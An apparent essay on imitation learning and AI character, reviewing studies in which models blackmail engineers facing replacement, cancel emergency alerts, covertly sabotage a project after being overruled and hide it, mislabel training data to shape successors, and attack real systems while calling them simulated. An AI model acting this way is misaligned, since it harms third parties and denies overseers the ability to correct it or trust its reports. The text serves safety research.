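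Reinforcement learning may explain the lost variety. Unlike behavior cloning, rewarding the best answer doesn't penalize a model for neglecting the other answers people give, so it can push the model toward answering the same way every time. Centaur's human-like spread in the slot-machine game fits this explanation. But the twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1. This may be because Centaur's base model, Llama, is weaker, or because the new studies were too unlike Centaur's training data.

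Peng and colleagues also found that the twins trusted both people and technology more than real people did. They list the training text and reinforcement learning from human feedback as possible causes. Lamparth and colleagues attribute their models' strategic preferences to both. To separate the two, researchers would need to run the same model through the same crisis before and after reinforcement learning. Neither wargame study did this, so the models' willingness to escalate may come from what people have written about war or from what developers later rewarded.

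## Situations that only an AI can be in

The wargame models played presidents and generals, so researchers could compare them with people in the same roles. Researchers have no human comparison group for situations a language model faces as itself, such as when an operator tells it that a newer version will replace it tomorrow.

### Copies, retraining and simulated worlds

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all starting from the same state. Identical twins are the nearest human case, but they have separate lives from birth. A developer can also change a model's values by retraining it, which adjusts the numbers inside it. Education and argument change people too, but people can dispute what they are told.

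A developer can shut down a model, keep its file, and restart the model years later exactly as it was. The closest human experiences are death, retirement and anesthesia, which people feel very differently about. Many models also begin each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Some people with amnesia live a little like this, but they have a home and relatives who remember their past.

Researchers test how models behave by inventing companies, emails and colleagues. A person in a psychology experiment knows it is an experiment because they remember arriving at the laboratory, but a model often has only the text it receives, which would look much the same if the company were real.

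Self-preservation has no settled meaning for a chatbot. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) points out that death is a fairly clear-cut state of a human body. A chatbot acting as if it were under threat might try to protect its hardware, the process serving all its current users, a single conversation, or a restorable saved state. The character it plays would have reason to object to the user closing the window if it were trying to preserve the conversation, but not if it were trying to preserve the saved state.

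### What a model can draw on

A model with no examples of its own situation can still draw on several kinds of related text, the largest of which is human writing. Shanahan and colleagues note that nearly everyone who says "I" in the training text is a person with a body and a finite life, so a model that continues such text may express a wish to survive. Models also imitate humans in harmless ways. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors", and that a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer.

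Fiction about AI is closer to the model's situation, but many of its machines turn on people to save themselves, as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Public discussion of AI risk also includes scenarios that experts wrote as warnings. In one of the best known, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it extremely unlikely that the model's training had rewarded that goal, so the phrase probably came from such stories.

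Transcripts of earlier assistants are the most direct precedent for these situations. They now circulate widely online, and Marks and colleagues think they influence the characters that newer models produce. But most show an assistant answering questions and contain little about how it should respond to being replaced.

### A model told it will be replaced

Suppose a model is handling a company's email and reads that a newer model will take over tomorrow. It then finds a message revealing that the engineer in charge of the change is having an affair. Four familiar characters would respond differently:

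| Character | On learning of the replacement | If asked to brief the new model | On finding the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing employee | Asks why, perhaps argues, then accepts it | Writes handover notes | Almost always ignores it |
| Person facing death | Pleads, bargains or makes peace with it | May stall | Might use it as a last resort |
| Fictional robot | Hides its reaction and looks for a way out | Misleads its successor | Threatens to reveal it |
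| Cooperative assistant | Keeps working and states any objection openly | Helps fully | Leaves it alone |

A model that has mostly learned from ordinary requests could follow any of these, because all four characters might answer a question about spreadsheets the same way. Like the two driving rules at the dark traffic light, the characters differ only in a case the examples leave out.

The model can weight each character, as an imitator could weight the different people who might answer a message from another civilization. But here the details of the situation change the weights. Suppose that, before reading the emails, the model put the odds of its text being a thriller rather than an ordinary office record at 1 to 9. If thrillers are 100 times as likely as office records to put an imminent shutdown next to a compromising secret, the emails raise the odds to 100 to 9, or about a 92 percent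 chance that the text is a thriller.

An AI trained to imitate human writing can behave in ways that are rare among people, because people write more about some events than others. Millions of employees have handed over their work to a replacement without incident, and hardly anyone wrote about it. A novelist who mentions an affair in the first chapter usually intends it to affect the plot. The AI can therefore learn what happens in stories about a situation instead of what people would do in it.

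### How the character gets chosen

Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-playing. On their account, a model continues the conversation as a character who fits everything so far, like an improvising actor, and keeps many possible characters open at once. They compare this to a chatbot playing twenty questions. The chatbot doesn't pick an object at the start, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits the same clues. A model told that it will be replaced would likewise have no settled reaction, and its first few sentences would narrow down which character it was playing.

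The main example of self-preservation in "Role Play with Large Language Models" is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his. But the paper's account is about models that have not yet been fine-tuned, and it describes the effect of fine-tuning on that account as unclear. It cites an experiment in which some kinds of reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. Imitation alone can't explain that increase, although reinforcement learning may have strengthened a character that the models had already learned through imitation.

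In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) described how little developers had specified about the assistant. They wanted a helpful, honest and harmless AI, but no such AI existed for the model to copy, and those three adjectives leave out most of a personality. In nostalgebraist's view, most of the noticeable traits of today's assistants come either from early, perhaps careless, choices or from models filling in what nobody specified. Telling the assistant that it is a next-word predictor makes this worse, because to work out what the character would say, the model then has to predict what a predictor would predict, which gives it nothing to start from.

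If this is right, what people write about AI, including their warnings, can help determine how AI behaves. A commenter called evhub agreed with most of the essay but doubted that talk of future alignment problems has a substantial effect. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's early training made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of good behavior made it behave better. This shows that such text can matter when there is enough of it, but not that the existing discussion has had much effect. Another reader of *the void* objected that models sometimes resist shutdown in tests, even though the assistant says it wouldn't when asked. The character that the model has learned may therefore differ from the one it describes.

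Marks and colleagues at Anthropic give developers' later training a larger role. Their persona selection model extends the persona explanation of emergent misalignment to all of this training. In their view, the training refines the Assistant, one of the many characters a model can simulate. Some evidence from inside models supports this. Researchers found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and it already existed before the later training, when it marked helpful human professionals.

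Some of the Assistant's preferences appear even where the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide between a task the model likes and one it strongly dislikes. In 88 percent of its completions, the model wrote the result that led to the task it likes, and in 1 percent it wrote the other result. Across many versions of this test, the model gave the two results about equal odds before its later training. That training may have changed more than the Assistant character, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. One extreme possibility is that the underlying model has goals of its own and merely acts the part of the Assistant. The opposite extreme is that the model is like an operating system with no goals, and all goal-directed behavior belongs to the characters it runs.

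They also admit that comfort with shutdown, coordination with copies and life without lasting memory are rare in fiction. Persona selection therefore offers the least guidance in situations that only an AI can be in, unless developers write the missing character themselves. That character may not be very human, since *A Case for Model Persona Research* allows for personas that are bundles of traits specific to AI.

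### The blackmail tests of 2025

Anthropic has tested how models act when they face replacement. Its report on Claude Opus 4, quoted in Simon Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, describes giving the model emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a larger study of 16 models from several developers. In its main scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) identifies two triggers for the harmful behavior, a threat to the model's continued operation and a conflict over its assigned goal.

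In another version, models could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert. Most models canceled it when they faced both triggers, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and said such a combination of events was even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

Researchers disagree about whether the models in these results had a stable tendency to protect themselves or were completing a story. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause at Anthropic and largely favored the second explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs across three tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of acting through software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think it therefore treated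 the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what its early training suggested an AI would do next.

Two results support this. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. An experimental model trained on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs had a blackmail rate of 19 percent, compared with 65 percent without them. Misalignment also fell during reinforcement learning, which suggests that later training had not accidentally rewarded such behavior.

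None of this makes the behavior harmless. A model that reliably turns to blackmail whenever its situation resembles a thriller has a stable tendency, even if the tendency came from fiction. Shanahan and colleagues similarly argued that someone tricked by a chatbot into sending money would take little comfort in knowing that it was only playing a role. If the behavior does come from stories, it should be rarer in undramatic settings, but real work can resemble a story too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which the volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

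### What later models did

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test, but Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved more often than later Claude models in situations unlike the training scenarios, so its near-zero blackmail rate was weak evidence of how it behaved in general.

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures by inventing scenarios and adjusting them until some model misbehaved. In one, a model is the main research assistant on a project that will remove another model's ability to say it withdraws its consent. The assistant has objected twice, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Eleven other models hid their interference in only 1 of 220 runs combined, although most sometimes blocked or changed the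 work openly.

Gemini also mentioned more often than any other model that the scenario might be a test. This doesn't explain much of its behavior, because it interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned this and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't.

Another experiment gave models some influence over their successors. Each model had to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The label recorded only whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". But the researchers told the models that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse such instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage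 refusals, Opus gave it only 3.3 percent of the time.

Juries do something similar when they think a law is unjust and acquit a defendant they believe is guilty. But a jury's verdict doesn't change the values of future juries, whereas in some of its written reasoning, Opus 4.8 described the labels as training "future versions of me". The model could have declined to answer, as a conscientious employee might. When "decline to label" was an explicit option, it usually declined, but it still gave the wrong label 16.7 percent of the time.

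Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking developers by this result, because they chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. They didn't search equally hard for subjects that would sway the other models.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In these experiments the scenario was fake, and the model might have taken it for real. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which the opposite happened. Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises where they had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's computers. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real organizations' systems.

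In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation, but it later decided it had relied too much on what they said they believed. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the same model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in about 1 percent of its steps.

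A probability calculation helps to show what went wrong. The odds that the surroundings are real should change with each new piece of evidence *E*:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid E)}{P(\text{simulated} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{real})}{P(E \mid \text{simulated})}$$

A model that has just read that it has no internet access might reasonably start at odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation. Two independent signs, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would bring the odds to about even. But if the model assumes that a good enough simulation would include every such sign, then each sign is equally likely either way, and no evidence can change the odds. Mythos 5 came close to this when it found many real websites and wrote that the simulation was "very elaborate".

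Mythos 5 shouldn't have needed to believe the systems were real to stop, because a small chance of harming strangers is a good reason to stop. In one replay of the incident, an interviewer asked it how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5 percent. When the interviewer asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent instead of stopping. Across all the replays where it admitted some chance of harm and was then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 percent of the time.

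Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which it mentioned that possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon that route, and in 22 percent of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

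The model's own recent activity seems to have been part of the problem. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time when three of the model's turns came in between. Similarly, the language models doing arithmetic made more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones, although the model here was continuing a plan rather than a series of sums.

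An unreleased research model did at least investigate whether the internet was real, writing about 50,000 tokens before concluding that it was inside a complete replica. Much later, it recognized the name of a real company and stopped attacking the company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It behaved much better when the instructions allowed it to end a broken exercise without penalty. In those replays, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target.

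Claude Opus 4.7 made a mistake that a human contractor might make. It realized it had found a real company, but assumed the company had agreed to take part, because the company's name was almost the same as the fictional one's. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 percent, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

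The mistake that Mythos 5 and the research model made is harder to explain as imitation of people, since a human contractor is unlikely to conclude that the entire internet is fake. The idea is less absurd for an AI, because developers do put AIs in artificial worlds. But Anthropic found no single cause in training. It saw some biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but this did not increase as training went on. The research organization METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

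Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took them in about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so the result does not show what they would do on the real internet.

nostalgebraist had suggested in 2025 that developers should tell models plainly how easy they are to trick, and encourage them to treat every situation as real because it might be. A model that followed this advice would not have to settle whether the internet was a replica before deciding to leave a stranger's computer alone. It would still need to know which systems it had permission to attack, and that was where Opus 4.7 went wrong.

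## Writing the demonstrations that humans never gave

When a racing kart drifts to the edge of the track, engineers can ask a driver how to steer it back. They can't ask anyone how an AI should hand over to a newer version of itself, because no human has ever had to do that. Some AI developers now write the missing examples. They describe how an AI should behave in situations particular to AIs, then train a model on the description, on stories about AIs that behave that way, and on sample dialogues. Much of this training is ordinary imitation, but the model imitates an invented character instead of a real person.

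*Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as calling generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. He says this is because smarter machines end up in environments less and less like those they trained in. Developers can't write an example for every such environment, so the examples they do write have to influence behavior well beyond the cases they describe.

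### A written character

Late in 2025, a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its values that was not in its prompt. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Anthropic confirmed the text was part of the model's training. In January 2026, Anthropic published the full document, which is more than 35,000 tokens long. Anthropic had previously relied on a list of principles for choosing between responses. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to use good judgment in novel situations, models need to understand why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways.

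Askell and colleagues ask Claude to think of itself as a new kind of entity, which need not resemble humans, fictional robots or earlier AIs, including earlier versions of Claude. When it considers memory, continuity or death, they want it to work out what those ideas mean for something like itself, without assuming that its case matches a human's. Applying the concept of death to Claude requires some view of what Claude's self is. They leave this open, adding that many human traditions encourage people to hold their ordinary idea of the self lightly.

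The instructions are much more definite about conduct. Claude may object openly to being paused or retrained, but it should not resist by lying, sabotaging work or trying to escape. This is closest to the cooperative assistant among the characters that a model facing replacement might play. A model could follow these instructions without deciding whether retirement is a kind of death.

For ordinary work, Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude ask what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from a human professional. For example, Claude often can't check who it is talking to or stop to consult a colleague.

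Anthropic also explains why it gave Claude values instead of training it only to obey. An AI that cared only about obeying would have no other values to fall back on if it stopped obeying in some situation. It would also be less like a human, and people have very little experience with minds unlike their own.

They prefer judgment to rules partly because they worry about how a model will generalize from a rule. A model that learned always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. The researchers who found emergent misalignment saw models generalize in a similar way, from narrow examples to a broad character.

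### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues tested which kinds of written example improve behavior in situations the examples don't describe. To reduce Claude Sonnet 4's misbehavior on the blackmail test and two similar ones, they first generated scenarios with the same structure as the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to use it. Although every example showed the right action in a very similar case, the misbehavior rate only fell from 22 to 15 percent.

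Next, the researchers added instructions to the prompt used to generate the transcripts, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed them before training. The assistant still declined, but it now discussed why. In one transcript, it reasoned that altering performance data would falsify records, and it planned to object openly to the unfair comparison that had given it a reason to alter them. Training on such transcripts cut the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set cut it to about 1 percent.

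Despite that result, these models did no better on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehavior. Training on cases like the test had left the test mostly unable to detect a problem. Anthropic stopped training on such cases after Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Advice to people

The most efficient training data put a person in the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can authorize a response. Claude discusses an earlier accident and suggests ways to speed up approvals, but it declines to pick the threshold for requiring approval, which it thinks the operators and executives should decide. Claude takes no actions with software in this example and faces no threat to itself.

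| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens, millions | Misbehavior on the three tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Cases like the tests, assistant declines | 30 | 15 |
| Similar cases, assistant also gives ethical reasons | about 30 | 3 |
| More of the same | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to people with a dilemma | 3 | 1 |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | about 3 | 19 |

The model trained on the advice data matched the best result from test-like cases with about 1/28 as much text. It also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on the separate audit, so its improvement extended beyond the tests.

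A Claude model drafted a response for each example, and another copy, given the relevant part of the constitution, then revised it. Most of the improvement came from this final revision, and the advice barely helped without it.

Reasons can rule out some of the rules that fit a person's actions equally well. The careful motorist's records fit both "drive only on green" and "stop only on red". If she had also explained that she stops at red because other cars may be crossing, that would have settled what to do at the dark light, where other cars may be crossing too. The model may have just learned to write reasons without acting on them, but the audit is some evidence that it does act on them.

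### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model, one that has not yet learned to hold conversations, on blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents that other models had written about the constitution. A separate set of stories showed fictional AIs acting in line with the constitution. None of this material targeted blackmail or the other tests.

The blackmail rate kept falling as the corpus of documents grew to about 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories cut misbehavior on blackmail and similar tests by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories showed the AI handling self-criticism or setting boundaries in difficult but ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues chose these themes because a model's knowledge of characters comes largely from human psychology. They aren't sure the themes mattered, since any stories about kind and ethical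 AIs might have worked.

Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from dialogues containing the same information. The researchers suggest that this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a dialogue may teach them that the assistant tends to make up answers on the subject. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open questions more in line with it and to blackmail less often, which is some evidence that they hadn't simply memorized the text.

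To test whether the benefit would last, they continued training versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions first trained on the constitution documents continued to do better than the one that wasn't, both on the tests and on a lighter form of the audit.

The gains from training on advice and on constitution documents carried over to separate audits, but the gains from training on cases like the test did not. The evidence for training on the stories alone comes from staged dilemmas, including blackmail.

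More varied training data also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations with harmful requests, added descriptions of software tools, and varied the opening instructions. Misbehavior on the tests then fell somewhat faster during reinforcement learning, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks in those conversations.

### Imitating someone who doesn't exist

Fine-tuning on the advice data is behavior cloning, but the demonstrations came from a Claude model instead of a human. The model revised its work against a document that humans had written with some help from earlier Claude models. In effect, the new model learns to behave as the old one did while reading the document, but without having the document to read.

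The trained model imitates a designed character, though one based largely on humans. The constitution gives the character a professional's ethics, the stories give it something like a healthy person's psychology, and the base model fills in the rest from what people have written. If the persona selection account is right, this training makes one kind of character more likely than others, so a character with a combination of traits that no human writer had ever put together might be harder to learn.

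By inventing a demonstrator, developers can show how an AI should behave when a company retires it, which more data about people could not do. This behavior is largely for people to decide, so developers can settle it by writing down an answer, whereas an astronomer's answer to a message from another civilization is a guess about strangers and may be wrong. Developers can still choose badly, and an answer that sounds sensible may have effects they did not foresee.

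The model also has to identify with the character, and it may do so only partly. Kutasov and colleagues asked their models what Claude thinks about various subjects and, separately, what "you" think. The answers differed in how well they fit the constitution, and some of this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. So a model can know a lot about how Claude is supposed to behave without fully treating the description as its own.

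### What a model reads about AI

The constitution documents work against a large body of existing text about AI, much of it alarming. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such text by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with fiction about menacing machines. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced serious dilemmas and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

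The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each posing a dilemma with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from material on AI safety, including articles and textbooks. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but Tice and colleagues produced none for the textbook-based ones.

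| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions, % | Misaligned choices, textbook questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The textbook column is the fairer test, because each article question had thousands of matching documents. Good examples helped as much on the textbook questions as on the article questions, while the extra bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. Guessing would produce a misaligned choice half the time, so the ordinary model's 45 percent suggests near-indifference more than a preference for misbehaving.

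The second row is relevant to nostalgebraist's worry that writing about dangerous AI helps produce it. Removing text about AI led the model to make better choices, so the existing discussion had some effect, at least on a small model before fine-tuning. But the filter removed news and science fiction as well as expert warnings, so the result doesn't show how much the warnings contributed.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later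 training to target, although some other ways of adding such documents caused lasting harm.

Adding the good documents only during the last tenth of the base model's training produced most of the benefit, and average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 points. But all the dilemmas were multiple-choice questions. Picking the right answer from two requires predicting what a good AI assistant would do, which is easier than noticing a dilemma in the middle of a long task and acting well.

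### Why the training often stays narrow

In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, another Anthropic team was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, and its work now includes investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

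The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempts also generalized poorly, and the advice data and the documents were the best of many attempts. "Often generalizes poorly" fairly describes a field in which developers' first attempts usually fail and some later version works.

How far the successful training generalized also depends on which differences between situations matter. Giving advice about a power grid looks nothing like running a company's email, but in both cases someone is tempted to break a rule to achieve a goal. A model that has learned to recognize that temptation and reason about it will do well in both. The September 2026 report on Claude's break-ins described situations where the temptation was harder to see, because the models were doing what looked like an exercise. Anthropic had used its newer training methods on every model released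 since Claude Opus 4.5, so the models involved had presumably learned that harming strangers is wrong, but they may not have recognized that they were doing so. That can't fully explain the break-ins, because Claude Mythos 5 sometimes admitted that its target might be real and carried on.

Some character traits can also generalize further than others. When Claude Opus 4.8 mislabeled transcripts to protect future models' willingness to refuse, it carried its ethical concerns into an unfamiliar job, but not its honesty. Auditors who checked only for harmful compliance might have counted this as a success.

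Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller models, and they have no systematic evidence about how their methods work as models become more capable, which is another reason for caution. Earlier safety training, based on chats, was good enough until models began to act through software tools. The newer training may also be getting harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may learn less about why a model acted from the admirable reasons it writes down.

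Training carries over more reliably when developers already know what the failure looks like. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattering the user. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers could already measure all ten failures with public benchmarks. Anthropic built its test for models that mistake the real internet for a simulation only after some models had made that mistake.

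## Tasks beyond any human's ability

Developers can write down how an AI should hand over to its successor, because they only have to decide what it should do. But when a task is beyond every human's ability, people can neither demonstrate it nor make up a demonstration. For example, developers can't write down a Go move that is better than any they can find.

The instruction "imitate the demonstrator" is unclear whenever the learner and demonstrator differ in ability. A stronger learner wastes its extra ability if it copies faithfully. A weaker one can't copy faithfully, and the instruction doesn't specify what it should do instead. Most AI systems are stronger than people in some ways and weaker in others, so both problems can come up in one task.

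### The copycat

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examines this in *Against mimicry*. He starts with a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it wouldn't plot to take over the world unless its user would.

Christiano thinks several objections to the copycat have answers. The idea of a user being in the AI's situation is unclear, but developers can imagine the user operating the machine by remote control. Predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve a problem, but the predictor can use planning software to work out which plan the person would choose. If the person is bad at the task, the AI can copy a person who has help from another AI.

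Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, built a working example of such assisted demonstrations. Operators with virtual-reality controllers steered two-armed robots through three tasks: moving a plate of eight small tomatoes, pouring wine, and passing a marker from one gripper to the other before standing it upright. They succeeded at most once in ten attempts at each task. A coding agent then wrote "guardrails", programs that alter the operator's commands when those commands are about to cause a failure, such as tilting the plate too far. The agent revised the guardrails after each round of attempts. In one round, operators stood the marker upright but knocked it over as the gripper let go in nine out of ten attempts, so the agent added a slow, controlled release.

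With the best guardrails, operators succeeded 70 to 90 percent of the time. Robots were then trained to copy the corrected commands, which a person and a program had produced together. These robots succeeded 60 to 70 percent of the time without an operator, with the guardrails still running.

But anyone can carry a plate of tomatoes by hand. The operators just couldn't do it through a robot, and they could immediately say what was going wrong. For a task that no human can do in any form, people may not know what a good attempt looks like.

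### When the copy can't be exact

Christiano thinks the copycat's most serious problem is that a machine can be superhuman in many ways and still be unable to match a human exactly. In his example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 percent. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

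By several natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time. The person never takes 10 seconds, so a slow success never matches anything the person does, while a collapse matches 5 percent of the time. An observer could also spot the robot at once from a slow success, but not from a collapse. Christiano adds that constant failure minimizes the KL divergence, which for two distributions *p* and *q* is

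$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Let *p* be the robot's behavior and *q* the person's. If the robot has any chance of succeeding slowly, this is infinite, because the probability of a slow success under *q* is zero. If the robot always fails, the value is ln 20, or about 3.

The result changes if *p* is the person and *q* is the robot. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary supervised imitation minimizes the divergence in this direction. Doing so pushes a learner to cover everything the demonstrator does, while minimizing the other direction lets the learner settle on one of those things and ignore the rest. If the robot never finishes in 3 seconds, the divergence is infinite whatever it does, so the measure gives it no guidance. But if one stacking attempt in a thousand finishes in 3 seconds, the divergence is lowest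 when the robot tries to stack the blocks 95 percent of the time, which is close to what people want. The robot can therefore learn from the same recordings to build the tower or to knock it down, depending on which direction of the divergence it minimizes.

People want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person in the recordings never does. A measure of similarity that counted a slow success as close to a fast one would lead the robot to do this. But someone would have to decide that the tower matters more than the speed, because the recordings don't contain that information. This is easy to decide for blocks but much harder for an answer to a legal question, where it is less clear which departures from an expert's answer are harmless.

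Weaker learners have similar trouble in practice. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that language models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from copying the long written reasoning of larger models. They did better when trained on a mix of long and short examples, or a mix of examples from larger and smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a strong model's reasoning can be too long or too complex for a small model to learn from.

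*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) proposes giving less weight to movements that a robot's body can't reproduce, so that the robot doesn't keep trying to copy them. In Christiano's example, though, the successful movements are the ones the learner can't reproduce, so ignoring them would leave only the collapses to copy.

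### Maximization, or meeting halfway

Christiano writes that the most obvious response is to maximize something instead of imitating. Developers could infer the person's goal and reward the robot for achieving it, or ask a rater to score how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. Either method could favor the slow tower. But mistakes in the reward can also lead maximization to favor actions no person would take. Christiano considered maximization the only response that researchers really understood when he wrote, but he tried to repair imitation to avoid some of maximization's risks.

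Christiano's main fix, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the human to do the task in a way the AI can copy. He describes a game with three players. Hugh, a human, always completes the task but tries to make his work look like the AI's. Arthur, the AI, tries to pass as Hugh. Eva, another AI, guesses which of them produced each attempt. In the block example, Eva would soon learn that towers built quickly come from Hugh, so Hugh would slow down, and Arthur could then pass as Hugh by building slowly. Neither AI is trying to achieve anything in the world beyond winning the game, so Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely than with maximization.

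In another example, from *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. Eva learns that anyone who collects a star is human. The AI may then keep chasing stars and score badly, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. If the human stops collecting stars, Eva has to find some other difference, and the process repeats.

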